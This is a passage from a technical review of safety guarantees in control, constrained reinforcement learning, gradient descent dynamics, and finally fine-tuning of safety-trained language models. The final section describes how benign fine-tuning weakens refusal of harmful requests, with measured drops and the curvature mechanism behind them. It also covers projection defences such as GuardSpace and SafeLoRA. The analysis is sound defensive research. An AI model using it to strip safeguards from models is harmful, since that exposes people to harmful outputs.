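| 0.4 s | 6 | 46.1 mm | 86 | 12.1 mm |

With the plain filter, most runs already failed at 0.1-second intervals, so longer intervals made collisions deeper but hardly more frequent. Some of the failures at 0.1 seconds may have come from the grid used to compute the unsafe region rather than from the interval length, because the grid's 2-centimeter spacing is larger than the median penetration at that interval.

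Borquez also states a proposition that the improved filter guarantees safety, yet the filter failed in 14 to 33 of 100 runs. The proof assumes that the safe controller keeps the car out of danger once it takes over. This holds in continuous time, but in the simulation the safe controller also had to hold each command for a full interval. Borquez acknowledges this remaining gap.

The quadrotor model in the 2024 simulation left its safe set at 1,000 updates a second. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls the difference between continuous and discrete time negligible at about that rate, and says it can cause noticeable violations at about 50. Both can be true because the error from holding a command constant between updates shrinks with the interval, but near an inactive point the filter's sensitivity grows until any fixed interval is too long.

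*Layered Safety* (2026) reports hardware tests in which experimenters rolled dodgeballs at a four-legged robot. The paper attributes the failures of a filter that plans ahead to its low control rate. A faster filter also failed at times, because it did not plan ahead and its model left out the robot's physical limits. The two filters differed in much more than speed, so the comparison can't show how many collisions a higher rate would have prevented.

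## Simulated benchmarks of constrained reinforcement learning

CPO's theorem allows such large violations that only experiments can show whether the method keeps costs within their limit in practice. In an influential early test, CPO usually exceeded the limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, and used it to compare CPO with methods that have no guarantee for individual updates, in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*. Achiam was also the first author of the CPO paper.

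### Safety Gym

In each task, a simple point robot, a car or a four-legged robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. The three robots, three objectives and two difficulty levels make 18 tasks. The simulator rearranges the layout before every episode, so a policy can't memorize a safe route. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step adds 1 to the episode's cost, and the average cost per episode must not exceed 25.

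The comparison included TRPO and PPO, a simpler related algorithm, each with and without a Lagrangian penalty on cost. The table shows averages over all 18 tasks, with three training runs per task. Each column is scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

| Method | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Total cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO, unconstrained | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
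| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

On a task where unconstrained PPO had a cost of 65, CPO's average score would correspond to a cost of about 49, and TRPO-Lagrangian's to about 26.

The Lagrangian methods were safer partly because they achieved less. With the four-legged robot, their returns were 0 and 0.05, compared with 0.55 for CPO, and a robot that makes no progress has fewer chances to hit anything. The comparison is fairer with the point robot, where TRPO-Lagrangian's return was a little over half of CPO's. Its excess cost there was 0.01, compared with 0.35 for CPO.

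Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors, and infer that their tasks are harder than those where CPO had succeeded. They did not test this explanation, and the errors could come from the surrogate, its linearization, or estimates based on only 30 or 60 episodes per update. They also left out the learned failure predictor that had helped in the original CPO experiments. The results don't contradict CPO's theorem, which assumes exact advantages and an exact solution.

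The Lagrangian methods also relied on approximations, but the resulting errors may have affected them less because these methods accumulate corrections. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and every update leaves the cost 5 higher than predicted. CPO calculates its penalty from scratch each time, so the cost returns to 30 after every update. A Lagrangian weight keeps growing as long as the measured cost is 30. This can correct a persistent error from any source, but only after the policy has violated the constraint.

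### A linear model of the next step

A safety layer corrects individual actions instead of policy updates. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, consider a quantity c, such as a temperature, that must stay at or below a limit C. A neural network learns how an action a changes c over one step:

next c ≈ c + g(s)·a.

The coefficients g can depend on the state s in complicated ways, but the prediction is always linear in the action. If the policy proposes an action a₀ that would take the prediction above C, the layer replaces it with

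a = a₀ − λg, where λ = max(0, (c + g·a₀ − C)/(g·g)).

For example, let c = 0.8, C = 0.9, g = 0.4 and a₀ = 1. The predicted value is 1.2, so λ is 0.3/0.16 = 1.875. The layer reduces the action to 0.25, which lowers the prediction to exactly 0.9.

Dalal and colleagues' safety filter corrects actions using a linear model with a learned slope. They prove that its formula gives the smallest sufficient correction when at most one constraint is active. The proof covers only the linear model, so it doesn't show that the real system stays safe.

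Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on a ball controlled by velocity, in one and three dimensions, and on a spaceship controlled by thrust, in a corridor and in a diamond-shaped arena. The network first learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. With the layer, they recorded no violations in any of the 10 training runs on each task. The usual alternative, penalizing the policy for approaching a wall, left many violations at every setting they tried.

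These tasks suit a linear model unusually well. All the walls are flat, so the ball's distance from a wall changes almost exactly in proportion to its commanded velocity. The layer also had a safety margin, and began correcting the ball 0.1 units from a wall, in a space 1 unit wide, and the spaceship 0.05 units from a wall. The spaceship needs such a margin because the formula has no term for existing motion. When the engines are off, the formula predicts that the distance to the wall won't change, however fast the ship is drifting.

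A curved constraint can cause the layer to accept an unsafe action. Suppose a robot must keep x² + y² at or below 1, and its action is the distance it moves along each axis. At (0.9, 0), the policy proposes the action (0, 0.6). The linear model predicts that x² + y² will stay at 0.81, so the layer accepts the action, but the true value becomes 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17. More training data would not help, because no linear model can represent the squared term. If the random actions are equally likely to point in opposite directions, the best fit already has the correct slope, (1.8, 0). A margin of 0.36 would be enough for moves of this size, but Dalal and colleagues didn't derive their margins from curvature.

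*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) re-tested the safety layer on six other tasks, with five training runs each. It also introduced its own method, the Unrolling Safety Layer. The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps after training.

| Task | No safety method | Safety layer | Lagrangian | Unrolling Safety Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
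| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 27.2 | 0.6 |
| Balancing a pole | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 48.4 | 18.8 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Safety Gym navigation | 5.4 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Driving | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The safety layer helped on most tasks but made almost no difference in Safety Gym. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the linear model and the layer's failure to look more than one step ahead. However, they also changed what the layer had to predict. Dalal and colleagues used distances, which shrink gradually as a robot approaches a wall. Zhang and colleagues used a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 when the robot does something unsafe, which gives a linear model very little slope to learn from. Their results therefore show that the layer doesn't transfer to such costs, but not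 how much curvature contributed to the failure.

The Unrolling Safety Layer estimates total future cost instead of the next step's cost. It trains the policy with a penalty on that estimate, then corrects each action with up to 20 small gradient steps instead of one linear jump. When Zhang and colleagues tried the correction without the penalized training, 38.9% of time steps on the speed-limit task were unsafe, three times the original safety layer's rate. Estimating future cost and using smaller gradient steps were therefore not enough on that task. The same variant had 0.6% unsafe steps on the quadrotor task, but this result is harder to compare with the others because the paper gives two different rates for the unconstrained quadrotor policy, 48.4% and 24.2%.

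### Removing CPO's line search

CPO's line search protects only against errors from linearizing the surrogate in the network's parameters. If those errors were the main cause of CPO's constraint violations, removing the search should make the violations worse.

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) ran CPO with and without its line search in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, using a KL limit of 0.01. Without the search, rewards varied more, but CPO learned to satisfy the constraints slightly faster. They suggest that the search makes learning more conservative because it usually leads to smaller steps. Smaller steps would also slow a policy's return to the constraint limit after a violation.

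This is some evidence that linearization in the parameters was not the main problem on these tasks. It doesn't rule out a problem with the surrogate itself, because CPO uses the same surrogate with or without the search.

The paper's own method, PCPO, takes an unconstrained TRPO step and then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the linearized cost constraint. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the true set of safe policies may not be convex, but argue that the linearization is accurate enough for small steps. Their main experiments used a KL limit of 0.0001. PCPO has the same worst-case bound as CPO, and at that KL limit and their discount factor of 0.995, the bound still allows an excess cost of about 560ε_C.

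Unlike CPO and the other methods, PCPO satisfied the constraints on every task. PCPO and CPO linearize the cost in the same way and used the same KL limit, so linearization alone can't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues point instead to CPO's recovery steps, which only reduce cost and, they argue, can slow learning.

### Building the constraint into the trust region

CPO's cost constraint affects an update only when the predicted cost would reach the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, argue that this makes the policy overshoot the limit and oscillate around it, especially when the cost estimates are noisy. Their method, C-TRPO, instead narrows the trust region in the direction of rising cost as the policy approaches the limit.

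Let m be the remaining margin, meaning the cost limit minus the current cost, and let A be the increase in cost that the surrogate predicts. C-TRPO adds a multiple of the following term to the KL divergence, and limits the sum:

A + (m − A) ln((m − A)/m).

For small A, this is about A²/(2m), so the same predicted increase uses more of the trust region when the margin is small. If the total limit is 0.01 and the multiple is 1, the predicted increase can be at most 0.44 with a margin of 10, 0.14 with a margin of 1, and 0.04 with a margin of 0.1. CPO would let the policy use the whole margin in one update if the KL limit permitted it.

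An exact version of this trust region would contain only safe policies, but calculating it requires the true cost of each candidate policy, so the program uses the first-order surrogate instead. The theorem that training never leaves the safe set assumes a continuous flow, finitely many states and actions, and a parameterization that can represent every policy. For finite updates, Milosevic and colleagues prove only a worst-case bound like CPO's. They therefore include a recovery rule under which C-TRPO, once the policy is unsafe, does nothing but reduce cost until it falls to 80% of the limit.

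They compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a newer benchmark, with five runs of 10 million steps per task. Four tasks reward speed but penalize exceeding a speed limit, and four involve navigation. The table shows four of the methods. P3O adds a penalty with a fixed weight to PPO's objective when the surrogate predicts a violation. Each cell gives the cost regret, which is the sum of the excess over the limit at every training iteration, followed by the final cost in parentheses.

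| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 1,324 (25.1) | 244 (18.8) | 2,774 (20.8) | 11 (21.2) |
| Half-cheetah, speed | 1,142 (23.1) | 105 (20.0) | 2,547 (25.0) | 228 (27.0) |
| Humanoid, speed | 117 (16.2) | 186 (12.2) | 1,110 (22.0) | 0 (4.2) |
| Hopper, speed | 3,568 (25.7) | 1,056 (20.4) | 6,076 (13.7) | 14 (14.6) |
| Racecar, circle | 2,247 (23.1) | 1,466 (21.7) | 4,890 (20.6) | 1,368 (13.1) |
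| Point, goal | 2,532 (28.2) | 2,460 (29.6) | 4,095 (28.4) | 1,215 (17.1) |
| Car, button | 6,067 (33.5) | 6,300 (36.8) | 10,343 (24.4) | 12,134 (40.9) |
| Point, push | 2,701 (28.9) | 2,626 (27.1) | 2,828 (13.7) | 832 (14.1) |

C-TRPO's regret was 70% to 91% lower than CPO's on three of the speed tasks, but only about 3% lower on two navigation tasks and higher on two other tasks. Its final cost exceeded Safety Gym's limit of 25 on three of the four navigation tasks. Milosevic and colleagues classify C-TRPO as probably safe at the end of training, but they base this on an average over all eight tasks.

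The ranking of CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian depends on the measure. CPO had lower regret on every task, but its final cost exceeded 25 on five tasks, compared with one for TRPO-Lagrangian. Oscillation, which is common in primal–dual methods, increases regret. A policy whose cost alternates between 5 and 45 adds 20 to the regret at every second iteration. Its average cost is 25, so Safety Gym's measure of total cost would treat it the same as a policy with a constant cost of 25.

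P3O has no guarantee for individual updates, but it had lower regret than C-TRPO on six of the eight tasks. It earned about as much reward as C-TRPO on the speed tasks, but much less on some navigation tasks (0.9 compared with 30.3 on the racecar task). On these benchmarks, having a theorem about each update or about the continuous flow was therefore a poor predictor of which method would violate its constraints least.

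*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) replaces C-TRPO's trust region with a penalty that is easier to use with large networks. While the policy is safe, the penalty applies only if the predicted cost would use up more than a chosen fraction w of the margin. With w = 0.2 and a margin of 10, an update can raise the predicted cost by 2 without penalty, and the next one by 1.6. This threshold is the discrete-time barrier condition, with the cost margin as h and w in place of λ. But a penalty only discourages violations, and the condition again uses a predicted cost.

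The paper distinguishes safe exploration, which requires every policy during training to be safe, from safe convergence, which requires only the final policy to be safe. The paper is less clear about which one its method achieves. The introduction describes strict feasibility during training, but the method section says the penalty allows unsafe policies in that period. The paper reports higher returns and tighter constraint enforcement than earlier methods of the same kind.

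### Isolating the causes

A policy can exceed its limit because of linearization, noisy samples, wrong value estimates, or an inaccurate solution to the update problem. Most benchmark comparisons change several of these at once, but a few experiments isolate one.

| What the experimenters changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Samples per update, cut to 1% (Yang and colleagues) | Cost and reward fluctuated more |
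| Iterations used to solve for the update direction, raised from 10 to 20 (Yang and colleagues) | Fewer violations |
| Noise added to the estimated cost values (Milosevic and colleagues) | More noise produced higher cost regret |
| Recovery rule added to CPO and removed from C-TRPO (Milosevic and colleagues) | C-TRPO without the rule still had lower regret than CPO with it |

Sampling noise can be large even with full batches. If the cost per episode in Safety Gym has a standard deviation of 50, the average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 9, which is more than a third of the limit.

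In a traffic-light task, one version of PCPO violated the constraint more than TRPO, which ignores constraints. This strange result led Yang and colleagues to test how they solved for the update direction, and they found that they had stopped too early the iterative method that approximates it. Without that experiment, someone could easily have blamed linearization for the violations.

The recovery-rule experiment shows that C-TRPO's trust region contributes to its lower regret. The experiment doesn't show that the trust region reduces linearization error, because the trust region also keeps policies further from the limit, which protects against every kind of error.

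None of these experiments isolates the linearization error. An experiment could do so by updating a single policy in the same direction with several step sizes, then running each new policy for enough episodes to measure its cost precisely. Halving the step should cut the linearization error to about a quarter, but would only halve the error in predicted cost that comes from a wrong slope estimate.

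A policy can satisfy the constraint and still behave unsafely, because the constraint limits only the average cost. An average cost of 25 per episode can mean 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode out of 40. Even an optimizer that makes no errors could choose either policy. Dalal and colleagues report violation counts, which are more informative than an average cost below a limit when an accident must never happen.

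## Measurements of gradient descent against gradient flow

The reinforcement-learning benchmarks could not isolate the effect of a finite step, because sampling noise and estimation errors were always present. In ordinary training, using all the training data for every update removes sampling noise, and a computer can calculate the gradient flow from the same starting point very accurately. Any difference between the paths of gradient descent and gradient flow then comes from the step size.

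### The descent lemma

*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) uses the name "descent lemma" for the more general bound derived earlier. Under this bound, an update must lower the loss if the step size η is below 2/S, where S is the largest curvature, unless the gradient is already zero. For a step size of 0.02, this guarantee requires the curvature to stay below 100, at least between the old and new parameters.

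A proof usually fixes S first and then chooses the step size η. But the curvature changes as the parameters move during training, so a step size that is small enough at the start may be too large later.

### Training at the limit

In their 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues trained eleven small networks, each with two different losses, on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of labeled photographs. They also tested larger image classifiers and a small language model. They computed the sharpness at regular intervals, estimating it from part of the data for the larger networks.

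They calculated the gradient flow with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta formula, which follows a curve much more closely than Euler's method, and shortened its steps as the sharpness rose. They then compared the flow at time t with gradient descent after t/η steps.

Along the flow, the sharpness rose for most of training, which the paper calls progressive sharpening. In networks with smooth components, gradient descent stayed almost exactly on the flow's path until the sharpness reached 2/η, then immediately began to leave it. Training then entered the regime already described, which Cohen and colleagues call the edge of stability, where the sharpness stayed near 2/η and the loss fell unevenly.

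One experiment tested whether the step size was holding the sharpness down by reducing the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new limit of 300.

In another test, they replaced the loss partway through training with its quadratic approximation at the current parameters. Before the edge of stability, training on the approximation gave nearly the same losses as training on the real function. At the edge, training on the approximation quickly diverged, while training on the real function continued to make progress. The stabilizing effect must therefore come from terms above second order in the loss's Taylor expansion.

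Satisfying the descent lemma would have required far more training steps. For VGG, a standard image classifier, the sharpness along the flow rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so a step size that was safe throughout would have to be below about 0.0009. Training would then take at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, it took 329, about one-fiftieth as many. This is the clearest case in which a guarantee's assumption fails and the outcome is still good. Training finished even though the lemma no longer guaranteed that each update would lower the loss, and some updates raised it.

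The pattern has exceptions. In shallow or very wide networks, or on easy data, the sharpness may rise so little that safe step sizes are practical. The language model and some networks with kinks in their activation functions diverged from gradient flow from the beginning. With momentum, which carries over a fraction β of the previous update, the sharpness leveled off at a different limit, which is (2 + 2β)/η for the most common version of momentum.

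Most real training uses small random batches of data, and the sharpness then doesn't settle at a predictable value. In one network trained this way, Cohen and colleagues found that the average effect of an update was often to raise the loss on the full dataset, whereas an update half as large would consistently have lowered it. Something similar may therefore happen with random batches, but one network is little evidence.

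### Why the oscillation stops growing

A function with three parameters shows how training can exceed the limit and recover:

f(x, y, z) = ½yx² − y − z.

This describes a valley whose floor is at x = 0 and slopes downward as y and z increase. The curvature across the valley is y, so the valley narrows as y grows. Gradient flow moves toward the floor and keeps increasing y, which is progressive sharpening.

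With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent makes the updates

x → x(1 − 0.1y), y → y + 0.1(1 − x²/2), z → z + 0.1.

The limit on the sharpness is 2/0.1 = 20. When y is above 20, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. A quadratic approximation would hold the curvature fixed, so x would grow forever. But the update for y contains −x²/2, which comes from a third-order term in f. Once |x| exceeds √2, y starts to fall.

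With starting values x = 0.1 and y = 20, y climbs to about 22.2 in 25 steps. The oscillation keeps growing and reaches a size of 4.6 at step 32. By step 38, it has pushed y down to 16.6, where the oscillation is shrinking quickly. Meanwhile, z has kept increasing by 0.1 per step. The sharpness then starts to rise again.

The same thing happens along the sharpest direction of any smooth loss. Let u be that direction and x the distance from the center of the oscillation. The gradient at that distance is approximately

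∇f + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where the loss f and its sharpness S are measured at the center. The middle term drives the oscillation, and it cancels out on average because x alternates in sign. The last term has the same sign on both sides, so its effects add up. Every step therefore also moves the parameters toward lower sharpness, with an effective step size of ½ηx². Damian, Nichani and Lee identified this effect in 2023 and called it self-stabilization. It explains why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, but not why it rises in the first place, which remains unexplained.

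### Flows that include the oscillation

Gradient flow can't describe the edge of stability, because its path doesn't depend on the step size η. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) therefore derives a different flow, the central flow, for the average position of the oscillating parameters. The central flow follows gradient flow until the sharpness reaches 2/η, then removes the part of the motion that would raise the sharpness further.

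In the valley, y stays at 20 only if x² averages 2. The central flow then moves only in the z direction, so the loss on the valley floor falls half as fast as under gradient flow. The loss at the actual steps is higher by ½ × 20 × 2 = 20, because they land on the valley's sides. Cohen and colleagues prove in the central-flow paper that the loss never rises along the central flow, which explains how training can make steady progress while the measured loss jumps around.

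"Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows" tested the central flow on six kinds of small networks, where it generally stayed much closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. The paper also derived central flows for two versions of RMSProp, an optimizer that adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients. At the edge of stability, the simpler version settles at an effective step size of 2/S, where S is the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, whatever learning rate the user chose. A proof that limits only the chosen learning rate may therefore not limit the actual steps as it appears to.

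The approximation is less accurate for large step sizes, large spikes in the gradient and networks with kinks. It also tends to be less accurate with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, than with squared error. Its derivation is informal, and it doesn't cover momentum or random batches.

Rod Flow treats two consecutive positions of gradient descent as the ends of a rod. The positions jump from side to side, but the rod's midpoint, length and axis can change smoothly. The midpoint moves according to the average of the gradients at the two ends, which avoids the Taylor approximation in the central flow. On a bowl with curvature S, the rod shrinks if S is below 2/η and grows if S is above 2/η.

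Regis and Chewi tested Rod Flow on three small networks, including a Transformer. Rod Flow stayed orders of magnitude closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. It was more accurate than the central flow on one network and somewhat less accurate on the other two. However, they started all the flows only after training had settled at the edge of stability, because no smooth curve can follow the sudden jumps that often come before that point.

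Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, started Rod Flow earlier and found that it let the sharpness drift far past the limit, just as gradient flow does. Edge Flow gives the size x of the oscillation its own equation,

ẋ = (S − 2/η)x,

so the oscillation grows exponentially as soon as the sharpness passes 2/η. Two more equations describe the center and direction of the oscillation. Marion tested the model from the start of training on three network types with two losses each, using 1,000 images. It reproduced the way the sharpness overshoots the limit and then swings around it. The swings died down in these networks, whereas in the valley function the next one is larger.

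| Model | What it tracks | Optimizers | When the sharpness first reaches 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central flow | Average position, and the size and directions of the oscillation | Gradient descent, two versions of RMSProp | Holds it at exactly 2/η |
| Rod Flow | Midpoint, length and axis of the rod | Gradient descent | Lets it keep rising |
| Edge Flow | Center, direction and size of the oscillation | Gradient descent | Reproduces the overshoot and the swings |

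All three models leave out random batches, and none has a proven bound on its distance from gradient descent. They can also be more stable than the training they describe. In the central-flow experiments, very large step sizes sometimes made the real optimizer diverge in the middle of training, but the flow never did. In Marion's experiment on a small network with a step size of 0.4, gradient descent diverged within a handful of steps, but Edge Flow remained stable when each step was divided into four. A proof that one of these flows is stable would therefore not show that gradient descent is stable, even though the flow's equations include the step size.

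### Carrying a proof from the flow to gradient descent

A theorem about gradient flow can still apply to actual training if the steps are small enough to keep the two paths close. Elkabetz and Cohen (Nadav Cohen, who did not work on the edge-of-stability papers) calculate how small. Suppose that both paths start at the same point and must stay within a distance ε of each other until time T. Near the flow's path, let the curvature be at most β in size and the gradient at most γ, and let no direction have a curvature below −m, where m is positive. It is then enough that

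η < εm / (βγ(e^(mT) − 1)).

The parameters move by at most ηγ during one step, so the gradient used for that step differs from the current gradient by at most ηβγ. Where the loss curves downward, nearby paths separate, and an existing error can grow exponentially at rate m. Adding up the errors until time T gives a distance between gradient descent and gradient flow of at most ηβγ(e^(mT) − 1)/m, which the condition keeps below ε.

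With β = 10, γ = 1, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, the step size must be below about 0.00007 for T = 5 and about 0.0000005 for T = 10. The descent lemma allows any step size below 0.2. In practice, gradient descent often stays close to the flow at much larger step sizes than such bounds permit, and Cohen and colleagues note in the central-flow paper that nobody has explained why.

The bound becomes much less strict if m can vary along the path, because the loss may curve downward only slightly where the flow goes. Elkabetz and Cohen prove that the downward curvature is slight there for several kinds of deep networks whose parameters start near zero. For deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation functions, they use this result to turn a proof about gradient flow into one about gradient descent. The new proof shows that gradient descent from a random start near zero reaches the lowest possible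 loss with probability 1, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The theorem applies only to sufficiently small steps, so it doesn't cover every step size that works in practice. It is therefore compatible with the 2021 experiments by Cohen and colleagues, in which gradient descent on a deep linear network did not follow the flow, even before the sharpness reached 2/η.

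For a safety property to carry over from the flow to gradient descent, the flow must also satisfy it with some margin. Suppose a policy with parameters w is safe when g(w) ≤ 0, and g changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. If the flow keeps g at or below −0.05 until time T, and gradient descent stays within 0.05 of the flow, then gradient descent is also safe until T. But if the flow reaches g = 0, as the safe gradient flow does on the disc, the same argument shows only that g stays at or below 0.05 under gradient descent.

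Once training reaches the edge of stability, gradient descent leaves the path of gradient flow, and arguments that assume it follows that path usually fail. The loss may still end up just as low, but the parameters pass through different values and can finish at different ones. This matters for any gradient-flow theorem about safety, including one about how fine-tuning can undo a language model's safety training. The experiments at the edge of stability measured how well training lowered the loss, and a low loss doesn't show that the parameters stayed within a safety constraint.

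## Fine-tuning experiments on safety-trained language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. When other people fine-tune these models by training them further on data for their own task, refusal can weaken even if the data contain nothing harmful. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and task and found that the refusal rate for harmful requests fell in 15. The drop was at most 5.6 percentage points after training on mathematics and between 26 and 44 points after training on general instructions. One model lost 64.5 points after training on code.

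All 16 runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. This needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, which changes every weight.

### The first-order argument for safe fine-tuning

If refusal depends on only a few directions in parameter space, an update orthogonal to all of them should not change refusal to first order.

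To find these directions, researchers use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a model's responses react to small changes in its parameters:

F = E[∇log π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x)ᵀ].

The average is over prompts x and responses y sampled from the model. A small parameter change Δ produces a KL divergence of about ½ΔᵀFΔ between the old and new response distributions. If x ranges over harmful prompts, refusal depends most on the directions given by the eigenvectors of F with large eigenvalues. Moving a distance s along a direction with eigenvalue λ produces a KL divergence of about ½λs².

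For example, suppose a model has a single parameter z and refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The Fisher information for z is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.0099 when p = 0.99.

Fine-tuning updates are far from random, so they may overlap harmfully with a model's sensitive directions even though a random update probably would not. If d of the model's n directions are sensitive, a random update has on average a fraction d/n of its squared length in them. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 3 billion parameters, that is about 3 parts in 10 million. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* but reject it as a description of real fine-tuning.

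### Defenses that project updates

A projection removes the part of an update that lies in chosen directions. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardSpace, which applies a projection to the inputs of each layer. GuardSpace runs harmful prompts through the model, records the activations that enter each linear layer, and finds the null space, meaning the input directions in which these activations have no component. A fixed projector then confines the LoRA correction to the null space at every training step. For example, if harmful prompts always gave a layer inputs of the form (a, 0), training could change only the weights on the second input, and the layer's output for those prompts would stay the same.

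For the recorded prompts, this protection doesn't depend on small steps or a linear approximation. If one layer's output stays the same, the next layer's input does too, and so on through the network, however large the correction grows.

The protection is exact only if harmful prompts don't use the null space at all. If the 520 recorded prompts have ten tokens each, they supply 5,200 activation vectors, which could span all 4,096 input dimensions of a typical layer in a 7-billion-parameter model and leave no null space. A usable projector would then have to include directions that harmful prompts use slightly. New prompts can also use directions that the recorded ones didn't.

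Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on clean mathematics data. The model gave harmful responses to 2.4% of malicious prompts before fine-tuning, 8.8% after plain LoRA and 2.8% after fine-tuning with GuardSpace. The GuardSpace model also answered slightly more mathematics problems correctly. The much larger gains that the paper emphasizes come from training data that includes unsafe examples, so they don't measure benign fine-tuning.

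SafeLoRA and AsFT use a different safety subspace. As *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains, SafeLoRA subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version. After fine-tuning, it projects an update onto this difference if the update differs too much from its own projection. AsFT keeps gradient updates in line with the safety subspace during training. Both methods keep updates inside the subspace, assuming that moving along it preserves alignment, whereas orthogonal methods treat any movement in a sensitive direction as harmful. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) instead projects safety training updates so that they don't disturb general abilities.

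Researchers disagree about whether safety has a subspace of its own. *LSSF* (2026) describes one that remains stable during fine-tuning and is separate from general capabilities. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion based on experiments, including tests that keep only the part of an update orthogonal to a candidate subspace.

In independent tests, Seth and colleagues found that AsFT and six other methods barely beat undefended fine-tuning and did not transfer across model families, with refusal rates of at most 22%. SafeGrad, which projects out conflicting parts of the task gradient, did much better, reaching refusal rates of 89% to 95% in four comparisons, up from 78% to 80% before fine-tuning. However, the paper sometimes labels this method SafeGrad/Vaccine, and Vaccine perturbs internal representations instead of projecting gradients, so projection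 may not explain all of the improvement. Each result also comes from a single run, and the comparison does not include GuardSpace.

A softer alternative penalizes movement according to its Fisher sensitivity. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) tests this on guard models, which screen for harmful content. Benign fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 9.2% to 17.1%, and the penalty brought it down to 3.6%. This is lower than before fine-tuning, so the penalty must have done more than preserve the original behavior.

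### How curvature undoes orthogonality

Springer and colleagues argue that an update can start out orthogonal to every sensitive direction and still lead training into them. An example with two parameters shows how. Let w matter for the new task and s for refusal, and let the fine-tuning loss be

−w + cws.

Training starts at w = s = 0, and the safety loss is ½λs². The gradient of the fine-tuning loss is (−1 + cs, cw), which at the start is (−1, 0) and has no component along s. Gradient flow follows

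ẇ = 1 − cs, ṡ = −cw.

Early in training, w ≈ t, so s ≈ −ct²/2 and the safety loss is about λc²t⁴/8. With λ = 100 and c = 1, the loss is about 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.78 at t = 0.5, so training five times as long multiplies it by about 625.

Smaller steps would not prevent this. Five gradient descent steps of size 0.1 give a safety loss of about 0.51, and shorter steps bring the loss closer to 0.81, the exact value under gradient flow. The first-order argument fails because it linearizes, using the gradient at the starting point for the whole path.

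For the general case, let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, H its matrix of second derivatives, and P the projection onto the d most sensitive directions. The paper's alignment instability condition has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and the rest add up to at most ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature coupling: ‖F^(1/2)PHg‖ ≥ γ.

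Hg is the rate at which the gradient g changes as the parameters move along g. In the example it is (0, −c), which points entirely along s.

Springer and colleagues also assume that the model's responses to safety prompts are ideal before fine-tuning. The safety loss is then the KL divergence from the original model on those prompts, which a KL trust region on the fine-tuning prompts would not limit. One theorem bounds the cost of a parameter change Δ:

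safety loss ≥ ½‖F^(1/2)PΔ‖² − O(‖Δ‖³),

where O(‖Δ‖³) is an error of at most a constant times ‖Δ‖³. The other bounds the drift along gradient flow for some initial period:

‖F^(1/2)PΔ(t)‖ ≥ γt²/2 − εt − O(t³).

Squaring the drift gives the paper's fourth-power law, which states that the safety loss grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴.

This formula counts λ twice. The third condition already includes the Fisher matrix, so γ in the example is √λ·c, or 10. That makes γ²t⁴/8 equal to the λc²t⁴/8 calculated above, and another factor of λ would turn 0.78 into 78. The proof in the paper's appendix gives γ²t⁴, without the extra λ. The extra factor matters when comparing models with different sensitivities.

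### Whether the safety loss must grow

The proof has a larger gap. The parameter change Δ grows in proportion to t, so the error term in the first theorem can be as large as a multiple of t³. For small t, an error that large would exceed t⁴ and make the bound vacuous.

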